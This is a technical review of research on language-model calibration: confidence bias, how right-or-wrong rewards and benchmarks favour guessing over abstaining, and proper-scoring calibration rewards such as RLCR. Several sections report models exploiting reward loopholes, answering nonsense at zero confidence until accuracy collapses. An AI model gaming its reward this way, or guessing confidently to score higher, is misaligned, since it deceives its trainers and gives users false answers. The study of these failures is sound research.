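Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked how likely it was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, whereas a sycophantic model would be expected to be more confident in the user's answer. On MMLU, average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for stated phrases. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

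OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved the same way, with confidence 8, 11 and 22 points higher on the three measures, so the problem isn't confined to small or open models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats any answer in its own reply as one it had reason to give. This is partly sound in ordinary use, because models tend to give answers they consider likely. But in the MMLU test, the researchers put every option, right or wrong, into the model's reply. Confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure, though only one could be right. When the user supplied the options, the totals were between 135% and 243%. The gap also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, though it was usually smaller.

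A user can use this without retraining the model, by pasting its answer into a new message and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it, since the totals were above 100%.

### Fine-tuning after RLHF

Other repairs change the model or its output probabilities. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) varies the temperature from token to token in chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen. Xiao and colleagues return to supervised training, fine-tuning the finished model on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They use cross-entropy on the correct letter and, in one version, on the question text as well. They work on the finished model because outside developers often have no access to earlier versions.

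Across several models and preference-training methods, this method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7%. The result agrees with the evidence that supervised fine-tuning can improve the calibration of an overconfident model. But the method needs labelled questions from the relevant subject, and because it teaches the model a new set of probabilities, it doesn't show that the old ones could still be recovered.

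Expected calibration error (ECE) rises again if training continues in pursuit of higher accuracy, so Xiao and colleagues add a term to the loss. The term sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence and pulls the confidence in each bin towards the model's accuracy on those questions. They say the term is needed because a perfectly calibrated model can only reach a certain accuracy, and any model above it must have some calibration error.

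This threshold can limit only what the network itself learns. Given enough data, a developer can correct the probabilities after training by replacing each reported set with the observed frequency of each option among the cases that received those probabilities. This removes the calibration error, and choosing the most frequent option each time can't lower accuracy, so a developer who can make this correction doesn't have to give up accuracy for calibration.

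## Rewards that count only right and wrong answers

A program can check some answers without human judgement, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a check in place of a reward model trained on people's preferences. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This removes the reward model's bias towards confident wording, but it gives the model being trained no incentive to state its confidence honestly or admit it doesn't know.

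### Stated confidence can drift

A reward that counts only right and wrong answers ignores the stated confidence r, as in the earlier case. If the model believes its answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, whatever r is. Training can still change r, because an RLVR algorithm makes all the tokens in a well-rewarded response more likely, including those that state the confidence. If the model sometimes writes "70%" and sometimes "95%" after the same answer, both versions receive the same average reward, so the changes cancel out over a large sample. But each update uses only a few responses, and if most of the correct ones happen to contain "95%", that number becomes more likely. The same network also produces the answers, so changes that make it better at mathematics can also shift its stated confidence. The reward does not correct either kind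 of shift by moving r back towards p.

### Guessing beats "I don't know"

Under this reward, "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer always has a positive chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and it will outscore a model that always declines to answer.

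GRPO shows how training acts on this incentive. Suppose the model produces eight responses to one question: a lucky correct guess, five wrong answers and two admissions that it doesn't know. The average reward is 1/8. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.875 for the correct guess and −0.125 for each of the other seven (before the usual rescaling). Training therefore penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If none of the eight responses is correct, their rewards are equal and the question has no effect on training. After the subtraction, the reward for admitting ignorance is never positive, and it is negative whenever another response is correct.

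### Why answer probabilities sharpen

The reward does not depend on stated confidence, but it does favour particular answer probabilities. On a single question, the expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, so any probability on a wrong response lowers it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this total is a linear function of the probabilities and so reaches its maximum at a corner, where a single correct response has probability 1. If a problem has two correct solutions, splitting the probability between them gives the same expected reward, so their claim that every optimum is a corner is too strong. But variety adds no reward, so the model can settle on one solution without losing any.

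A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the effect but does not remove it. The earlier example, in which a belief of 0.7 became an answer probability of 0.992, used this reward of 1 or 0.

The sharpening can carry over to questions that the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a question that closely resembles a training question will also get an answer with a probability near 1. That answer may be wrong, however, because correctness can change abruptly. Altering one number in a problem may make the model's conclusion false even if its line of reasoning stays the same. This is a plausible explanation for confident errors on new problems, but it doesn't establish how often they occur.

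### Rising confidence in Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME24, a set of problems from a difficult American school competition, and sampled eight answers to each. The model's average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, equivalent to a drop in standard deviation from roughly 0.08 to 0.03. By the end, confidence was so uniform that it was of little use for judging which answers to trust.

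They also report that positive calibration error, the expected calibration error (ECE) counted only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the overconfidence therefore existed before this training began. On problems from another competition, every untrained model they tested had an ECE above 0.3. The size of the increase is uncertain because AIME24 has only 30 problems and the experiment used one model.

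Ma and colleagues use this second measure because a rise in accuracy alone can lower ECE during RLVR. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer and right half the time, so its ECE is 0.40. If training raises its confidence to 98% and its accuracy to 70%, ECE falls to 0.28, even though the model is now more confident in its wrong answers. The small fall in ECE that Yaldiz and colleagues found after GRPO came mostly from higher accuracy.

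But positive calibration error has the same weakness. Confidence exceeds accuracy throughout this example, so the two measures are equal and fall together. The Qwen3-8B result is informative because the error rose even though accuracy improved.

### The case against accuracy benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument about guessing from training rewards to the tests developers use to compare models. They study hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, and begin with pretraining. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once,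 the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. They examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine mark responses only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions a reply that admits ignorance may score lower than one with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a method that makes a model decline more often can appear to make the model worse.

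Two OpenAI models show the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first asked only the questions, then added an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
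| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making more than three times as many errors. The second comparison shows that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, and that its accuracy was lower in the first because it abstained instead of guessing.

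The example also weakens the claim that accuracy scores control what developers do, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declined to answer, which lowered its accuracy. The incentive is real, but its effect on developers' decisions is harder to measure than its effect on a test score.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then has an expected score of

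p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints it as 2.) The table gives the expected score for answering, and the model should abstain wherever that score is negative.

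| Belief that the answer is right | No penalty | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving t points for abstaining and none for errors creates the same incentive, because rescaling one set of scores and adding a constant gives the other. Exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such rules.

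Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question should state its scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, and that developers should apply such rubrics to the benchmarks they already use. A separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main scores still rewarded guessing. When the prompt states the rule, the same model can guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if they carry a large one.

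With a single penalty, a response shows only whether the model's belief p is above or below the threshold t, so at t = 0.75 beliefs of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same behaviour. In the terms of Schervish's theorem, this rule puts all its weight on one threshold. Testing the model at several thresholds narrows the range in which p could lie.

### A test with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check, then with it.

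| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | L = 1, rule unstated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raises every model's score whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to favour the check in this test. Stating the rule raised all four models' scores even without the check, most of all for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

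Accuracy also rose by one or two points when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. But in that case Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers, so the result doesn't show that abstaining and accuracy are compatible.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by declining every question, so they were overconfident even when told the penalty. This also suggests that using a large penalty as a training reward is risky, because a model whose accuracy is below t could learn to decline everything, leaving no correct answers to reinforce.

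### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, and that benchmarks with unstated rules are closer to ordinary use in that respect. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly needs a sensible default when nobody states one. The right default depends on the question, because a wrong guess about a lift's load limit does more harm than one about an acronym.

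They also accept that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude, because people often express doubt while answering. But giving credit for hedged answers would be hard to justify on current evidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

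Another proposal is to keep accuracy scores as they are and report a calibration score beside them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most benchmarks already judge whether each answer is right, so a developer would only need to also collect a confidence score.

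Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it still gives its users only false answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the calibration column and the penalty as compatible reforms. The column tests the whole range of reported confidence, while the penalty changes the headline score that developers compete on.

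Researchers also disagree about how much scoring reform can reduce hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) maintains that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucinations, and that right-or-wrong grading adds to them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. That is true if the model is willing to decline almost every question, but a useful model will answer some questions with a confidence of 0.8. Even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated, one in five of those answers will be wrong. A penalty for wrong answers controls how much risk is worth taking but doesn't eliminate errors.

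### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some benchmarks now score models this way. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. L is therefore 1, and answering raises a model's expected score when it believes its answer has a probability above 0.5 of being correct. At launch the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the original version with a score of 44.

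In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if errors were not penalized, but if each error subtracted 3 points, the same responses would score about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 2 for Claude Fable 5.1.

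The firm's overall ranking of models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 (2026), gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to "non-hallucination". The firm defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct. If non-hallucination is one minus that rate, answering a question correctly instead of abstaining can lower a model's score. For example, a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 22/32, or 69%. If it answered the last ten questions correctly too, the rate would rise to 22/22, or 100%, and the two measures' contribution to the index would fall from 8.4 points to 7.8. The net score avoids this problem because it subtracts errors instead of dividing them by the number of responses that are not correct.

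Artificial Analysis (2026) avoids choosing a single threshold in its Decision Index v2, which tests how well models choose among given options. The index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level problems, with an added option to decline. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed for existing benchmarks. If r is the model's probability for its chosen answer and c is 1 when that answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the score is

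50 × (1 + c − (r − c)²).

The formula follows from the credit for abstaining. Suppose a user accepts the answer whenever r is above a threshold t, and otherwise receives a credit of t. The average payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is rc + (1 − r²)/2, which is the same formula rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 77 on the index and GPT-6 Luna 76, while the best of the smaller models built specifically for such decisions scores 73. Better confidence reports can make up for lower accuracy. In one test, a model passes a document only if it answers all 15 questions about it correctly. Clef passed 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24%, but their scores were equal because Celeris had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.15 against Clef's 0.27. For a given answer, only the Brier part of the score depends on the reported probability r, so an honest report does best.

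## Rewards that add a confidence score to correctness

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else ignores the confidence a model states. Developers can address this by scoring that confidence with a proper scoring rule and adding the score to the reward. For any given answer, the model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting how likely it believes the answer is to be right. But the model also chooses the answer, which affects the confidence score. The expected score is highest when the model is certain whether its answer is right or wrong, so an answer it knows is wrong can earn the same confidence score as one it knows is right. Whether the combined reward still favours good answers depends on the scoring rule and its weight.

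### Correctness minus the squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward of this kind called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence r between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

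c − (r − c)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r². Suppose the model believes its answer is right with probability p. The first term is worth p on average, and the expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as before. The expected reward is

p − (r − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (r − p)².

For an answer with probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is r = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right is also the best one to give. If a model gives one candidate answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, reporting honestly earns an expected 0.36 with the first and 0.09 with the second. Reporting 0.9 for the first answer lowers its expected reward to 0.27. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index uses the same formula, apart from rescaling.

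### When a wrong answer earns more

The two terms need careful balancing. The table gives the expected reward, under four rewards, for the best available answer reported with honest confidence. Under all four, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if it is given with a confidence of 0. A negative entry therefore means that a model would earn more by giving such an answer than by making an honest attempt.

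| Belief in the best answer | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + doubled Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If p is the model's probability that its answer is correct, the expected reward for honesty with the doubled Brier term is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. With the log score, it is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.648. With the Brier score alone, a nonsense answer has a higher expected reward than an honest one unless the model is certain.

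The confidence report stays proper in all four columns, since r = p is the best report for whichever answer the model gives. A gibberish answer with 0% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but its report doesn't show how likely the model's best answer was to be right. Under the doubled Brier term, a model gives gibberish at 0% whether it believes its best answer has a 0.1 or a 0.45 chance of being right, so the report can't distinguish the two beliefs.

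This can happen without the network planning a wrong answer. If a few sampled responses to a hard question happen to be "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and they receive more reward than the honest attempts, training makes such responses more likely.

Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding the problem. Let the reward be λc − S(r, c), where λ is the payment for a right answer and S is a proper penalty on the confidence. When the model reports honestly, its expected reward changes with p at the rate

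λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

A better answer never gets a lower reward if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. (The last line of the published proof omits λ and reverses the signs, but the stated condition is correct.) For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is enough.

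### Conditions on the two rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, also let the reward for correctness vary with the stated confidence, r. The reward can be any pair of smooth functions, f(r) for a right answer and g(r) for a wrong one. They call the pair "non-hackable" if it has three properties. First, as r rises, f(r) never falls and g(r) never rises. Second, an honest report is optimal. Third, the expected reward for an honest report never falls as the chance of being right increases.

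These properties reduce to a short test. The expected reward is pf(r) + (1 − p)g(r). For r = p to be the best report, the slope must be zero there, so pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0. This has to hold for every belief, which gives

f′(r)/(1 − r) = −g′(r)/r.

This common value must never be negative, and if it is positive everywhere, no other report does as well as the honest one.

To check the incentive to answer well, put r = p in the expected reward and take the slope in p. The terms in f′ and g′ cancel, leaving f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this gap is smallest at a confidence of 0. The only remaining requirement is therefore

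f(0) ≥ g(0).

At zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this requirement, because both earn 0. Doubling the Brier term breaks it, because the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one 0. The log score breaks it too, because the right answer's reward falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

The test also identifies rewards that do not make honesty optimal. Sahoo suggests protecting calibration during reinforcement learning by adding a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the probability of the model's chosen option and the correctness of that option. Sahoo did not test the idea. This penalty is the absolute score, which is improper, but squaring the difference would make it proper.

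### The link to abstention thresholds

These rewards are closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) and answering pays only above a confidence of t. Suppose a developer applies that rule at every threshold, counts the model as answering whenever r exceeds t, and adds up the results with weights w(t). The rewards are then

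f(r) = ∫₀ʳ w(t) dt and g(r) = −∫₀ʳ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this form is non-hackable. They also prove that every non-hackable reward is a reward of this form plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong ones, where the constant for right answers is at least as large as the other. The plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one consists of only these constants.

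RLCR corresponds to weighting each threshold t by w(t) = 2(1 − t), since integrating up to the stated confidence r gives 2r − r² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one. The weights fall as t rises only because the penalty t/(1 − t) punishes errors more at high thresholds. If the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer were the same at every threshold, the weights would be equal, as in Schervish's theorem for the Brier score.

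Setting w(t) = 1 instead gives a reward of r for a right answer and r + log(1 − r) for a wrong one. This reward passes the test even though the penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence is infinite, so an unbounded penalty isn't harmful in itself. The log score fails because it also penalizes a right answer without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

The choice of weights doesn't change the optimal report, but it does change how much expected reward a model loses by overstating or understating its confidence. If the model's belief is 0.7, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. With w(t) = 1, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 by only 0.05. Tan and colleagues trained models on eight non-hackable rewards, ordered from the lightest penalty for overconfidence (the plain correctness reward) to the heaviest (w(t) = 1). As predicted,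 overconfidence generally fell as the penalty grew. The exception was a Qwen3 model on hard mathematics, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

### Models that learned not to answer

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would find the loophole in the log score. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and has to predict the next draw. It is also allowed to answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0. Most predictions in this task have a chance of being right well under the limit of 0.648.

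Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 10,000 examples. With the Brier term, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log term, it answered −1 at 0% confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its ECE was 0.00. The log term reduced accuracy much less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model kept answering there, with an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

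Tan and colleagues found that the loophole affected training on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. For one version, HotpotQA-Modified, they randomly removed two passages from each question, which makes the question much harder if those passages held the answer. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Added to the correctness reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
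|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Doubled Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

On DeepMath-103K, both the log score and the doubled Brier score drove accuracy to about zero at every level of difficulty. On HotpotQA-Modified, hard questions lost a larger share of their right answers than easy ones. The doubled Brier score reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, and the log score reduced it by 68% and 90%. In percentage points, the log score's losses were largest on the easy questions, because the model had few right answers to lose on the hard ones. The relative losses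 fit the theory, since a model's best answer to a hard question is more likely to fall below the limit. The log score also did more harm than the doubled Brier score, as expected from its higher limit.

The theory is worse at predicting where a model will find the loophole. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely fell, perhaps because it was above both limits. But accuracy on the hard BigMath problems was only 32%, and the doubled Brier score barely reduced it. On the easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was slightly above the doubled Brier score's limit and still collapsed. The model may have learned to give up on the harder problems and then started doing the same on the easier ones. Tan and colleagues leave it to later work to explain when the loophole appears.

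Reducing the weight of the log score to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, prevented the collapse. With this weight, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and Tan and colleagues converted it to a probability from 1/202 to 201/202. Every report was therefore above the 1/203 threshold.

They also suggest clipping reports at 1/203, but this works only with the small weight. The full-weight log score collapsed on DeepMath-103K even though the conversion already kept reports away from 0. At full weight, a right answer earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence whenever that confidence is below about 0.27, so to prevent this by clipping, the developer would have to forbid every report below that level.

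Training with either the Brier score or the log score, but no reward for correctness, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. Damani and colleagues saw the same drop when they continued training an already accurate model on the Brier score alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, nevertheless use the log score alone, and avoid the collapse by not letting the score affect the answers. Their model, Llama-3-8B, first answers a trivia question. Training then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, which the model states as a whole number from 0 to 10. They clip the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite, and deduct 3 points if the model doesn't follow the required format.

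In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later applied this method to Qwen3-8B after ordinary training for correctness. Average ECE fell from 31.5% to 16.9% on eight sets of mathematics problems and from 51.5% to 24.0% on eight sets of general questions, while accuracy hardly changed. A proper score used alone is therefore safe as long as it can't reward the model for changing its answer.

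### Results with RLCR

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The paragraphs included both of those needed for the answer in a third of the questions, one in another third and neither in the rest, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question and left out the usual division by the group's standard deviation.

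They tested the model on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions that included both paragraphs needed to answer them, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The comparison model received only the correctness reward.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
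| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.37. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE got worse. The trained model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost every answer, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

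RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, and its model used the whole range of confidence. On the other datasets ECE was 0.21, about half the starting value but still large. Damani and colleagues looked at cases where repeated sampling produced several incompatible answers to one question. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence in those answers added up to about 1, as it should. On other datasets the total often exceeded 1, so the model was still overconfident.

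The RLCR model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, while the comparison model had to give a number straight after its answer. This difference could have explained the RLCR model's better calibration, so Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the comparison model and removed it from the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, adding the analysis lowered the comparison model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it raised the RLCR model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

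An alternative reward for abstention gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model trained with it matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 when the prompt told it never to abstain and to state a confidence. The abstention reward only requires the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 0.5, whereas RLCR's reward covers all such thresholds.

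RLCR also improved calibration in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems from BigMath, the RLCR model had an average ECE of 0.10 on three mathematics tests, compared with 0.26 for the model trained with the correctness reward, and the two were equally accurate. A version that first received supervised fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on non-mathematical questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt restored most of the lost accuracy.

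Results with other starting models were less consistent. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after training with the correctness reward and 0.09 after training with RLCR. The drop for Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* claims "no loss in accuracy". The HotpotQA results fit that claim, with a difference of under one percentage point. Ma and colleagues found larger losses on some harder tests when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and, in separate runs, on programming. The mathematics figures for the correctness reward come from prompts that also asked the model for its confidence.

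| Accuracy | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC23 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC24 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME24 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME25 | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 27.8% | 24.8% |

RLCR scored higher on the three easier mathematics tests and lower on the two hardest. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, a gap of seven percentage points is about two answers. The lower scores on LiveCodeBench are stronger evidence because they appear in both versions. Asking for a confidence score also reduced accuracy. The model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4% on the five mathematics tests without that request and 57.4% with it, while RLCR averaged 56.5%.

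Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between gradients. Training can lower an overconfident model's average confidence by making high-confidence responses less likely, but those responses tend to be right more often. Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but making right answers more likely also raises accuracy, bringing it closer to the inflated confidence. If the calibration loss is the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy, accounting for this removes the conflict, because a shift towards right answers raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence.

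RLCR's reward suggests another explanation, though nobody has tested it. A model that solves a problem with probability p and honestly reports p has an expected reward of p², which is almost flat near zero. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under the correctness reward. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 0.09 under RLCR. A model that reports low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward from getting better at them, which would fit losses concentrated on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Halving the weight of the Brier term would help, because a right answer would then receive at least 0.5 more reward than a wrong one at any confidence.

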